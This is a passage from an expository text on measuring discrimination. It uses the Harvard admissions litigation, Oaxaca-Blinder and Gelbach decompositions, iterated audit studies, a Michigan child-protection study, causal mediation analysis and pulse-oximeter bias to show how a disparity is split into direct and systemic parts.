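The fullest public argument about whether to control for an organisation's own ratings comes from university admissions. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group opposed to racial preferences, accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers give each applicant academic, extracurricular, athletic, personal and overall ratings. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether to control for the personal rating, which covers qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness.

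Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) set out the case against using an organisation's own grades and ratings as controls in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*. Peter Arcidiacono had been an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), and Josh Kinsler had worked for it as a consultant. Their data cover six admissions cycles and exclude recruited athletes, children of alumni and of Harvard staff, and applicants with donor connections.

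Among the remaining applicants, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian Americans and 4.89% of white applicants, so the raw gap slightly favoured Asian Americans. Here is how the estimate changes as controls enter the model:

| Controls added at each step | Asian American coefficient |
|---|---|
| Demographics | +0.057 |
| Academic record | −0.434 |
| Interactions involving race and gender | −0.565 |
| High school and neighbourhood | −0.378 |
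| Harvard's ratings, except personal and overall | −0.466 |
| Personal rating | −0.330 |

These coefficients come from a logit model, which predicts the logarithm of an applicant's odds of admission, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A coefficient of −0.466 multiplies the odds by about 0.63, and one of −0.330 by about 0.72. From the third row down, the coefficients apply to men whom Harvard did not label disadvantaged. For such an applicant with a 10% chance of admission, the model without the personal rating predicts a 15.0% chance if Harvard treated him as it treats similar white applicants, and the model with the rating predicts 13.4%.

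In the model without the rating, which covers 128,422 applicants, the average penalty for Asian Americans is 1.02 percentage points, against an admission rate of 5.19%. Adding the rating cuts the average penalty by nearly half, to 0.54 points, which is still statistically significant. The coefficient falls by only 29%. The two measures can differ because the coefficient describes one subgroup, and because adding a strong predictor changes the scale of logit coefficients.

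The raw gap would have been misleading here because Asian American applicants had much stronger academic records, and the estimated penalty appeared only after the model controlled for those records.

### Did race affect the personal rating?

Arcidiacono and colleagues offer evidence that race influenced Harvard's personal rating. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, 22% of Asian Americans received a high personal rating, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. The four groups fell in the same order on the overall rating, in which Harvard openly allowed readers to consider race.

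They then modelled the personal rating itself, controlling for hundreds of characteristics, including Harvard's other ratings. They estimate that Asian Americans would have had 20% higher odds of a high rating if Harvard had treated them as white. Adding controls usually shrank the racial differences in Harvard's ratings, but it enlarged the differences in the personal and overall ratings.

Alumni interviewers rated Asian American and white applicants more similarly than Harvard's readers did. The alumni gave high personal scores to 50.3% of Asian Americans and 49.9% of white applicants, while the readers gave them to 17.6% and 21.3%. A similar model showed no difference between the two groups' personal ratings at the University of North Carolina. Shortly before the trial, Harvard rewrote its guidelines and instructed readers not to consider race when assigning the personal rating.

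None of this evidence measures applicants' kindness or courage directly, and Harvard's readers saw essays and recommendation letters that the database did not contain. Some of the difference may have started in the letters. Among the academically strongest applicants, 38% of Asian Americans received a high rating for their counsellor's letter, compared with 45% of white applicants. The model controls for these letter ratings, but a single number can't capture everything in a letter. If school counsellors wrote less warmly about Asian American students, Harvard's rating could have reflected their bias even if its readers added none.

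Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that Asian Americans were stronger on the measured characteristics that predict a high personal rating, and so were probably not much weaker on the unmeasured ones. Economists often reason this way. The argument seems fairly convincing for unmeasured academic talent, but less so for personality, because good grades may be a poor guide to how someone comes across in an essay. The evidence makes it more likely than not that the personal rating contains some bias, but doesn't show how much.

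Their preferred model also controls for many other scores that Harvard's readers assigned, including the academic and extracurricular ratings. They acknowledge that if race lowered any of those scores for Asian Americans, controlling for them would make the penalty look too small. So both sides included some of Harvard's judgments in their regressions.

### The case for keeping the rating in

Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, controlled for the personal rating and found no statistically significant penalty. He also included the athletes, alumni children and other special applicants whom Arcidiacono had left out, and he modelled each year separately because applicants compete only with others in the same year. Eighteen economists, including George Akerlof, Guido Imbens and Janet Yellen, defended his choices on appeal.

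In *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae*, Akerlof, Baum, Dynarski and colleagues (2020) argue largely from omitted-variable bias, which arises when a model leaves out a factor related to both race and the outcome, as income was for the lender. Their own example is extracurricular activities, which Harvard considers and which may differ by race. They say the personal rating captures important qualities that no other variable in the model measures, and that excluding it therefore probably exaggerates the effect of race.

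They also argue that researchers should be able to justify their controls before seeing the results, and should exclude an available variable only for a compelling reason. Otherwise a researcher could drop any variable that undermines the finding and invent a justification afterwards. They think Arcidiacono had no compelling prior reason or compelling evidence to believe that race determined the personal rating.

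The omitted-variable argument can't settle whether auditors should control for a rating. A fair rating would be related to both race and admission if the groups really differed in personal qualities, but so would a rating that a university had invented purely to mark one group down. Admissions officers' use of the rating shows that it influenced their decisions, but a biased rating would influence them too. Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that if use in decisions were enough to justify a control, any organisation could discriminate by creating a rating that penalises a group and then asking auditors to control for it.

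The advice to justify controls in advance is sound, but it doesn't clearly favour keeping the personal rating. The rating was vague, and the readers who assigned it could use race in the overall rating, so there were reasons to suspect it before anyone ran an admissions regression. Studying racial differences in the rating involves looking at data, but not choosing controls by their effect on the admissions gap. OFCCP made the same distinction in 2006 when it required proof that the factor itself was tainted.

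A simplified version of the earlier grading model shows what the two sides were really disagreeing about. Suppose admissions officers learn about personal qualities only through the rating. As before, a is their own treatment of the group, b is the weight they give the rating, d is the effect of race on the rating among equally appealing applicants, and l is how strongly the rating reflects real personal qualities. Let D be the average difference in those qualities between the groups. Then:

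gap without the rating = a + b(d + lD)

gap with the rating = a

The two estimates differ by b(d + lD). The data can show the racial gap in the rating, d + lD, but not how much of it is d. Harvard's defenders in effect attributed the whole gap to real differences (d = 0), and SFFA's side attributed it to race (D = 0). If both sides were partly right, the effect of the whole process, a + bd, lies between the two estimates. If Asian American applicants had stronger personal qualities, so that D was positive while d was negative, both estimates would understate the penalty.

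### What the courts decided

According to Akerlof and colleagues, the trial judge, Allison Burroughs, found a "reasonable econometric basis" for leaving the personal rating out, because race might have affected it. She also thought that leaving it out probably overstated the effect of race. She therefore considered versions of Card's model both with and without the rating, and treated both as useful evidence.

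When the model included the rating, it showed no significant penalty, and the estimated effect of being Asian American was slightly positive in three of the six years. Leaving the rating out produced a penalty well below 1 percentage point, which Burroughs called slight. A penalty of half a percentage point would still be about a tenth of the admission rate for typical Asian American applicants. Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019, concluding that racial animus or conscious prejudice had not caused the statistical disparities.

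Both sides also made claims about Card's model without the rating that seem to conflict. Arcidiacono and colleagues say that removing only the rating produces a significant penalty. The economists' brief points out that without an interaction term Burroughs had borrowed from Arcidiacono, the model shows no significant penalty in five of the six years. Both statements could be true, because a penalty can be too small to detect in one year's data but clear in six years' data combined. Splitting the data into six equal parts makes standard errors about 2.4 times as large. On that rough arithmetic, the coefficient of −0.330 from Arcidiacono's model would not be significant in a typical single year, but the one of −0.466 would be.

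The choice of which applicants to include mattered, as did the personal rating. Adding the athletes and other special applicants to Arcidiacono's model, with no other change, reduced the average penalty by a quarter.

The appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2020. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, so the court could uphold the ruling without finding that Card's model was better.

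In June 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and held that Harvard's race-conscious admissions were unlawful. The majority cited the appeals court's finding that Harvard's consideration of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. That figure measured the effect of using race in admissions as a whole, not bias in the personal rating. The majority did not decide whether the personal rating was biased or whether a regression should control for it.

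## How can a disparity be split into the part that runs through the rating and the part that does not?

When Arcidiacono and his co-authors added Harvard's personal rating to their model, the average penalty for Asian American applicants fell from 1.02 percentage points to 0.54. An auditor can report that, in a purely arithmetical sense, 0.48 points of the penalty run through the rating and the other 0.54 do not.

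The standard way to split a gap between two groups is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it for rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied the idea to wage regressions in 1973.

The two-tier lender again has half of group A but only 30% of group B in its upper tier. This time its officers also treat the groups differently. They approve 80% of group A's upper tier and 40% of its lower tier, but only 75% and 36% of group B's. Overall, the lender approves 60% of group A and 47.7% of group B, so the raw gap is 12.3 percentage points.

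Write p(m) for the share of a group in tier m, and r(m) for the group's approval rate in that tier. Then:

raw gap = Σₘ [pA(m) − pB(m)] × rA(m) + Σₘ pB(m) × [rA(m) − rB(m)]

The first sum is the part due to the tier mix:

(0.5 − 0.3) × 0.80 + (0.5 − 0.7) × 0.40 = 0.080

The second is the part due to approval within tiers:

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.043

Of the 12.3-point disparity, 8.0 points come from the ratings the model gave people, and 4.3 come from how officers treated people within each rating.

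The regression version handles several controls at once, including continuous ones such as income. The analyst fits a separate regression for each group, with intercept α and slopes β. A least-squares line passes through the group's averages, so the gap between the average outcomes splits in the same way:

gap = (X̄A − X̄B) × βA + [(αA − αB) + X̄B × (βA − βB)]

If X is 1 for the upper tier and 0 for the lower, group A has an intercept of 0.40 and a slope of 0.40, and group B has 0.36 and 0.39. The formula again gives 8.0 and 4.3.

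Some software also divides the second part between the intercept and each control. Those figures deserve little trust when a control is a category, because they depend on how the analyst codes it. With the coding above, the intercept contributes 4.0 points and the tier 0.3. If the analyst codes the lower tier as 1 instead, the intercept contributes 5.0 and the tier −0.7 for the same lender.

### The order matters

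The formula uses group A's approval rates to value the difference in tiers. An auditor could just as well use group B's:

(0.5 − 0.3) × (0.75 − 0.36) = 0.078

The tier mix then accounts for 7.8 points, and approval within tiers accounts for 4.5. The 0.2-point difference arises because moving to the upper tier raises the approval rate by 40 points in group A but 39 in group B.

We can think of the two versions as repairs in a different order. If the lender fixes the model first, group B's approval rate rises by 7.8 points, and retraining the officers adds 4.5. If it retrains the officers first, that adds 4.3, and fixing the model adds 8.0. (This assumes that approval rates within a tier would stay put when the model changes, which is a causal claim and needs its own defence.)

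The order makes little difference for this lender, but it can make a large difference in other cases. If the officers approved 40% of group B in both tiers, the raw gap would be 20 points. The tier mix would account for 8 of those points at group A's approval rates. It would account for none at group B's rates, because a better tier would not help anyone in group B, so a lender defending its model would presumably prefer to use group B's rates.

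One option is to average the two versions, as Kitagawa's formula did, which gives 7.9 and 4.4 points here. This is the simplest case of Shapley averaging, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. Averaging gives a single number for each part, but that number combines the answers to two different questions and may not be the answer the auditor wanted.

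With several controls there are more orders to choose from. Suppose the lender's model produces a numerical score, and group A is half a standard deviation ahead on both the score and income. Within each group, score and income have a correlation of 0.5. In a regression with both controls, one standard deviation of score raises approval by 12 points and one of income by 4. The raw gap is 10 points, and 2 remain after both controls. This is how the other 8 divide:

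| Method | Points assigned to the score | Points assigned to income |
|---|---|---|
| Add the score first, then income | 7 | 1 |
| Add income first, then the score | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley average | 5 | 3 |
| Gelbach's decomposition | 6 | 2 |

The economist Jonah Gelbach's method does not depend on the order in which controls are added. The analyst takes each control's coefficient from the regression that includes all the controls and multiplies it by the difference between the groups' averages for that control. This gives 12 × 0.5 = 6 for the score and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for income. The products always add up to the full change in the group coefficient. For the lender with two tiers, the product is 0.2 × 0.395 = 0.079, or 7.9 points.

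I would trust Gelbach's method over a sequence that one party to a dispute picked, but it still requires judgment. If the model computes the score partly from income, some of income's influence runs through the score, and Gelbach's method assigns that influence to the score. Whether this is right depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### "Explained" is not "justified"

Economists usually call the part of a disparity due to the controls "explained" and the rest "unexplained". The parties to a dispute often treat these words as verdicts, using "explained" to mean innocent.

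Two lenders could have identical records that match the figures above. At the first, half of each group would repay, but the model has wrongly assigned the lower tier to 200 group B applicants who would repay. At the second, only 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay, and the model has sorted everyone correctly. The tier mix "explains" 8.0 points at both lenders, but those points reflect the model's bias at the first and a real difference in risk at the second.

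A variable can explain a disparity without justifying it, as in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Because it applied the rule to everyone, a decomposition that controlled for diplomas would explain the racial gap the rule produced. As Bohren and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court still found discrimination, because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job. The Court compared Black and white employees who could do the same work, whereas comparing people with the same diploma would have shown no gap.

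### Total, direct and systemic discrimination

The classic method is to start from the raw gap and look for discrimination in what remains after the controls. Bohren and colleagues instead start from total discrimination among equally qualified people, subtract the direct discrimination at the last decision, and call the remainder systemic. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic theory, matches the total measure to what it calls ex-ante discrimination and the direct measure to what it calls ex-post discrimination.

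The auditor first chooses a focal decision, such as the loan approval, and then the earlier decisions whose effects the audit should count. The reference qualification is whatever people bring from outside that set. The auditor can therefore legitimately control for a variable from outside the set, but not for one that a decision inside the set produced, because holding it constant would remove part of what the audit is meant to measure.

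To isolate the systemic part, the auditor applies one group's approval rule to both groups, so that only their tiers can differ. Take the first lender, where half of each group would repay. All 500 of group A's good risks are in the upper tier, against 300 of group B's. The lender approves 80% of the former. For group B the rate is:

(300 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.36) / 500 = 59.4%

Total discrimination among good risks is therefore 20.6 points. If officers applied group A's rule to everyone, they would approve 64% of group B's good risks, so the systemic part is 16.0 points and the direct part 4.6. Under group B's rule, the systemic part is 15.6 points and the direct part 5.0. The split still depends on the order in this framework, and Bohren and colleagues offer the average of the two orders as a third option.

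The next table uses that average throughout. All the figures are percentage points and come from the same 2,000 applications.

| Who counts as equally qualified | Total | Direct | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the same tier | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| All applicants | 12.3 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Applicants who would repay | 20.6 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The systemic part falls entirely on applicants who would repay, because only they could lose a place in the upper tier. At the second lender, where the tiers are accurate, total discrimination would be 5 points among applicants who would repay and 4 points among those who would not, all of it direct.

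Systemic discrimination can arise in two ways. In the kind Bohren and colleagues call informational, equally able people end up with different records, as when the model marks down good borrowers. In the technological kind, earlier discrimination changes people's ability, for instance by denying them training.

The remedy for the informational kind depends on what is wrong with the score. If the score is simply too low for one group, an officer who knows the size of the gap can add it back. If the score is less accurate for that group, no adjustment by the officer will recover the missing information, and the lender has to collect better data on the group or ignore the more precise information it has on the other.

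### How an iterated audit works

A conventional audit study sends employers matched applications that differ only in the name at the top. This measures direct discrimination at one decision. Bohren and colleagues extend the method to a chain of decisions and call the result an iterated audit. With an internship followed by an entry-level job, it works like this:

1. Send matched applications for the internship under names that suggest different groups. This measures direct discrimination at the first decision.
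2. Establish what the first decision puts in front of the second decision-maker. Here it is a line of experience on the résumé.
3. Send applications for the job with and without that line, again under both sets of names. This measures direct discrimination at the second decision, and also how much the line is worth to each group.
4. Give each group the chance of having the line that the first step implies, and calculate its success under its own treatment and under the other group's.

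Adding up the gaps from separate audits isn't enough. A small gap in internships could have large effects if employers insist on experience, and a large gap could have none if employers know about it and make allowances.

These steps describe the constructive version of the method, which works when the first decision has only a few possible results. For something as variable as a recommendation letter, the researchers instead produce whole letters as each group would receive them, attach them to applications, and compare the responses. This shows how much the letters matter but not which of their features cause the harm.

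### Two field experiments

The published article, which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, reports one field experiment of each type. The figures below come from its October 2024 draft. (The 2023 working paper has different experiments, so its numbers don't match.)

The first experiment sent fictitious applications to automotive firms, a sector where earlier research had found an especially large racial gap in callbacks. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. With one line of experience, the rates were 31% and 27%.

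The effect of this on later careers depends on how many jobs there are to apply for. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. If that estimate is right and each application succeeds independently, one opening gives 14% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants a first job. Eight openings, the median in the study's cities, give 70% and 45% a first job, and thirty give 99% and 90%. The gap in experience is therefore widest in markets with a moderate number of openings.

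The study found that total discrimination in the second round was nearly double the direct part at the median number of openings. An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have missed about half of the total.

I am less confident in that share than in the existence of the effect. Experience raised callbacks by about 5 points for white names and 14 for Black names. The systemic part on a single application is therefore more than twice as large when calculated with Black applicants' callback rates as with white applicants'. The difference between the two effects of experience is also imprecise. It is 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.4 in a regression with 1,001 observations, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The firms also came from a sector chosen for its large gap, so the result can't be generalized to all employers.

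The second experiment concerned women applying for jobs in science and engineering. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write recommendation letters. The letters for men put more stress on independence and leadership. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates from three sets:

- Set A had male names and letters written for men.
- Set B had female names and the same letters as set A, with the pronouns changed.
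- Set C had female names and letters written for women.

Comparing A with C gives total discrimination, which was 28.6% of a standard deviation in the likelihood of hiring and 31.4% in the proposed wage. Comparing B with C gives the systemic part, which was 26.6% for hiring and 42.7% for wages. Comparing A with B gives the direct part, which was small and statistically insignificant. For wages, the direct part slightly favoured women, so the systemic part exceeded the total.

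The experiment had no fourth set with male names and letters written for women, so it measures only one of the two orders. It can't show whether a "female" letter would have hurt a man as much.

The researchers also ran the obvious regression, controlling for how much each letter used language about ability, leadership, standing out and independence. These controls removed almost none of the gap between sets A and C. An auditor who reduced the letters to these few scores might have concluded that the letters did not matter, when they accounted for nearly all of the gap.

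The use of machine-written letters is a weakness of the design, although real letters also differ by gender. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) examined a large sample of reference letters from the academic job market for economists in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* and found that women received fewer letters that stressed ability and more that stressed hard work. This supports the first link in the chain, but not the size of the effect on hiring.

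In one experiment in the 2023 working paper, Bohren and colleagues tested whether employers could correct for biased records if told about the bias. Before rating résumés, managers learned how discrimination had produced the differences in work experience on them. Résumés with Black names and the weaker work history still scored about 20% of a standard deviation lower than those with white names and the stronger one, and almost none of that gap came from the names.

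### Screeners and investigators in Michigan

Researchers can't send fictitious children through a child-protection agency, so the Michigan study that opened the discussion of reference qualifications had to split its disparity using more than 200,000 real cases.

The comparison requires each child's potential for later maltreatment at home, which nobody observes for a child in foster care. Baron and colleagues solved this with the near-random assignment of calls to screeners. Imagine a screener whose calls almost never end in placement. Nearly all of that screener's children stay at home, so their outcomes show how common later maltreatment would be if every child stayed. No such screener need exist, because the researchers can extrapolate from those who come close. They do this separately for Black and white children, and then:

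share of at-risk children placed = 1 − (share of all children left at home and later maltreated) / (share of all children at risk)

If 20% of children are at risk, and 18% both stay at home and are later maltreated, the agency must have placed a tenth of the at-risk children.

Only around 2% of calls about white children and 3% of calls about Black children lead to foster care, so the extrapolation is short. A lender that refuses half its applicants probably doesn't employ loan officers who approve nearly everyone, which it would need for a similarly short extrapolation.

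Among children whose cases reached an investigator, investigators placed Black children at a rate 1.7 percentage points (50%) higher than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Over the whole process, the gap was 1.1 percentage points.

Rough arithmetic shows why the screeners' share of this gap was a range, 13% to 19%. Screeners passed on calls about Black children 5 points more often, and the rounded figures imply that investigators placed about 3.4% of the white children who reached them and 5.1% of the Black children. The screeners' part is the 5-point difference multiplied by one of these two placement rates, which gives 0.17 or 0.26 points. In this simplified version the whole gap is 1.3 points, and the shares come to 13% and 19%. We would therefore expect this range from order dependence alone.

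Splitting the disparity by type of child changes what it means. Among children with potential for later maltreatment, 8.5% of calls about Black children ended in placement, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. Among the other children, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The decomposition shows where the disparity lies, but working out whom it harms also requires knowing how placement affects children. Earlier research in Michigan found that at-risk children of both races do better in foster care. So the agency may have failed white children by leaving them in danger, and placing fewer Black children to close the gap could make things worse.

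The audited system can also produce the group label. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, note that studies of discrimination often rely on measures of race that are not independent of the process under study. In Michigan, they found that investigators' records of race differed from self-described race for 8% to 9% of Black and white children. These errors reduced the measured disparity in placement by about 24%.

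### When the qualification is missing or disputed

Splitting a disparity this way depends on the reference qualification. In an experiment, researchers set it themselves by writing identical résumés. In Michigan, near-random assignment let researchers estimate how common it was in each group. Many audits can do neither, as with the personal qualities of Harvard's applicants.

Auditors usually fall back on a proxy, which can share the bias of the variable it replaces. Suppose the auditor of the first lender uses an outside credit score to decide who would repay. The score is accurate for everyone in group A. In group B, the lender's model marked down 200 good risks, and the score wrongly marks down 100 of them too, so those 100 people drop out of the comparison. Measured total discrimination among good risks falls from 20.6 points to 14.8, and the systemic part from 15.8 to 9.9. If the score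 marks down all 200, the systemic part is zero, as it would be if the auditor had conditioned on the tier.

Random errors would instead mix good and bad risks in both groups. Errors that the proxy shares with the lender's model are worse, because the agreement between the two looks like evidence that both are right.

Better data won't settle a disagreement about what the qualification should be. Suppose the lender charges more in the lower tier, and 50 of the 200 misplaced good risks would repay at the upper tier's interest rate but default at the lower tier's. The lender says these 50 are bad risks because they would default on the loans it offers them. Without them, the approval rate for group B's good risks is 62%, and total discrimination is 18.0 points. A critic says they should count as good risks because the lender's own pricing would make them default. Including them raises total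 discrimination by 2.6 points, to 20.6.

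## When does such a split have a causal meaning?

At group B's approval rates, the lender's 12.3-point gap splits into 7.8 points for the tier mix and 4.5 for approval within tiers. This split is calculated only from records of what happened. Concluding that the model lowered group B's approval rate by 7.8 points and the officers lowered it by another 4.5 would also require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

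Statisticians write these comparisons with potential outcomes, the results that the same person would get under different conditions. Let G be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, let M be the tier, and let Y be 1 for an approval. For each applicant, M(g) is the tier the model would assign if the applicant belonged to group g, and Y(g, m) is the decision the officers would make if the applicant belonged to group g and had tier m. The records contain only one tier and one decision per applicant, and the other potential tiers and decisions are hypothetical.

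### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The controlled direct effect is the average change in approval from switching the group while holding everyone in one chosen tier:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

If the records can stand in for the hypothetical cases, this is −5 points in the lender's upper tier and −4 in the lower. The signs are negative because the comparison runs from group A to group B.

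The natural direct effect also switches the group, but leaves each applicant in the tier he or she would have had as a member of group A:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Half of group A is in each tier, so this averages −5 and −4 to give −4.5. The matching natural indirect effect keeps the officers' treatment of group B throughout and changes only the tier:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

This indirect effect is −7.8 points, which adds to the direct effect of −4.5 to give the total effect of −12.3. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) instead defines the indirect effect at the reference group's treatment, which gives −8.0 here. Adding the direct effect to that gives −12.5, which overshoots the total by 0.2 points because the order of the two changes matters, as it did in the decomposition.

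In Pearl's hiring example, which takes men as the baseline, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change if men instead had the same distribution of qualifications as women.

A path-specific effect isolates one route among several. Suppose the tier depends partly on income, W, and income affects approval only through the tier. In group A, 60% have a high income, and the model puts 70% of these and 20% of the rest in the upper tier. In group B, 40% have a high income, and the model puts 60% of these and 10% of the rest in the upper tier. The overall shares are still 50% and 30%. To isolate the path from group to tier that bypasses income, the auditor keeps group B's incomes and changes only how the model treats a given income:

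PSE = E[Y(1, M(1, W(1))) − Y(1, M(0, W(1)))]

Under the model's rule for group A, 40% of group B would reach the upper tier instead of 30%. Reaching it raises group B's approval rate by 39 points, so the difference in rules has an effect of −3.9 points. The other −3.9 points of the indirect effect come from lower incomes. The formula doesn't settle whether the lender should be held responsible for that part, which is a moral question.

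### What the auditor has to assume

The −4.5 and −7.8 points are a natural direct effect and the matching indirect effect only if nothing unseen affects both tier and approval. Suppose half of each group has steady work, which both the model and the officers can detect but the auditor cannot:

| | Group A, upper tier | Group A, lower tier | Group B, upper tier | Group B, lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
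| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| With steady work | 80% | 20% | 85% | 35% |
| Approved, steady work | 84% | 56% | 78% | 49% |
| Approved, no steady work | 64% | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| Approved, all | 80% | 40% | 75% | 36% |

The bottom row matches the lender's records exactly. But the officers' approval rate for group B applicants is 6 points lower in the upper tier and 7 points lower in the lower tier than for group A applicants with the same work history. The true direct effect is −6.5 points, and the indirect effect is −5.8. The auditor's split therefore attributes to the model 2 points of the gap that the officers caused.

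The assumption that rules this out is called sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that under it the data determine both natural effects. Let X stand for recorded characteristics that group membership did not affect. The assumption has two parts, where ⊥ means statistical independence:

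{Y(g′, m), M(g)} ⊥ G | X

Y(g′, m) ⊥ M(g) | G = g, X

Group membership must be as good as random among people with the same X, and the tier must be as good as random among people with the same group and X. Each group and tier must also occur at every value of X.

Even a randomised experiment doesn't guarantee the second part. Imai and colleagues discuss one in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a free-speech issue or a threat to public order. The experimenters randomised the report, but not the attitudes through which it supposedly affected tolerance. Conservative students might have cared more about order and also viewed the rally differently. An experiment that randomises the names on job applications has the same weakness if a screener then rates the applications, because the ratings aren't randomised.

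### Why system-produced variables break the assumption

Raters usually see material that the auditor doesn't, such as the essays and letters that Harvard's readers saw. If the people making the final decision also see it, that material affects both the rating and the outcome. An auditor can sometimes remove this confounding by obtaining the material.

Measuring a confounder of tier and approval isn't enough when group membership also affects that confounder. Suppose employers lay off group B workers first, so that group B applicants have shorter job tenure, L, and both the model and the officers consider tenure. If the auditor doesn't adjust for tenure, it confounds the relationship between tier and approval, but holding it constant removes any effect of group membership that runs through tenure.

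The natural effects have a deeper problem here. Y(1, M(0)) gives an applicant the tenure of a group B member when officers decide, but the tier that would have followed from the tenure of a group A member. To compute its average, the auditor needs to know how each applicant's two tenures are related, and nobody ever has both. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) recounts a 2005 proof by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl that, in most settings, a variable like tenure makes the natural effects impossible to determine. Researchers call it a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story, because the calculation uses two different values of the variable for the same person.

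This is probably the usual situation in audits. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (2025) notes that in health research, social and economic position affects nearly every other cause of a mediator and an outcome. It's similarly hard to name many causes of a credit tier or a job grade that race or sex doesn't affect.

### Interventional effects

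One remedy changes the quantity. Instead of giving each applicant the tier he or she would have had in the other group, the auditor imagines giving everyone a tier drawn at random from one group's distribution. Write R(g) for a draw from group g's tiers:

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, R(1)) − Y(1, R(0))]

Nobody now needs two tenures at once. If the auditor has recorded tenure and nothing else interferes, each term follows from the data:

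E[Y(g, R(g′))] = Σₗ Σₘ E[Y | G = g, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | G = g) × P(M = m | G = g′)

Using interventional effects does not make up for missing data on tenure. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* (2026), a study of Korean panel data that lacked measures of disease severity, describes the advantage of interventional effects in that setting as one of definition, not identification.

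The interventional indirect effect can also be nonzero when the mechanism it is meant to measure doesn't exist. Suppose half the lender's applicants are old customers. The model puts old customers from group B in the upper tier 40 points less often, but officers ignore the tier for old customers because they know them personally. For newcomers, the model treats both groups alike, and the upper tier raises approval by 40 points. Nobody loses a loan through the model's treatment of group B. Yet the effect is −4 points (0.20 × 0.20, with both differences averaged over all applicants), because tiers are drawn at random from each group's tiers, so a newcomer can draw a tier that the model would only have given to an old customer.

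Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that these effects can fail in this way and advises against reading them as evidence of a mechanism. They still measure what would happen under a policy that reassigned the tiers.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

An auditor who cannot observe steady work can ask how much it would have to matter. Let h be the number of points by which steady work raises approval. Let d be how much more common steady work is in group B than in group A within the same tier, averaged over group A's tiers. Then:

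true direct effect = −4.5 − hd

In the example, h is 20 and d is 0.10, which gives −6.5. If h were 30, d would have to be −0.15 for officers to be treating the groups alike, meaning that within tiers, steady work would be 15 percentage points less common in group B. Marking group B down tends to make steady work more common in group B within tiers, so the auditor has some reason to doubt this explanation.

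The more cautious alternative is to report every value the data allow. Only 30% of group B is in the upper tier, and 75% of them were approved. If all of group B were placed in that tier, 22.5% would be approved if officers refused everyone newly placed there, and 92.5% if they accepted them all. The same reasoning gives 40% to 90% for group A. The controlled direct effect in the upper tier could therefore be anywhere from −67.5 to +52.5 percentage points, even if group membership is as good as random. Bounds this wide won't settle a dispute, and narrowing them requires further assumptions.

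An average can also hide how many people each path harms. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half. Each path also benefits the people the other harms, so nobody is worse off overall.

Even under sequential ignorability, the lender's records are compatible with a wide range of effects on individual applicants. A direct effect of −4.5 points could mean that being treated as a member of group B causes 4.5% of applicants to lose a loan and no one to gain one. It could also mean that 32.5% lose a loan and 28% gain one.

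### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin, and it tends to read too high for dark-skinned patients. A doctor may see a reassuring number for someone who needs help breathing. If the audited system includes the hospital's devices, the system produces the reading, and an audit that compares patients with equal readings would hide the harm.

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the racial difference in mechanical ventilation runs through oxygen measurements. It separates this path from those through other measurements taken after admission, such as laboratory results and vital signs. The data cover 37,222 intensive-care admissions at hospitals across the United States and 4,897 at one hospital in Boston.

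| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black relative to white patients | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share ventilated, percentage points (95% interval) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of first ventilation, hours (95% interval) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect is tiny on who gets ventilated but larger on duration, especially in Boston. When Zhang and colleagues ignored the other measurements, the estimated indirect effect could change sign, so separating the paths mattered.

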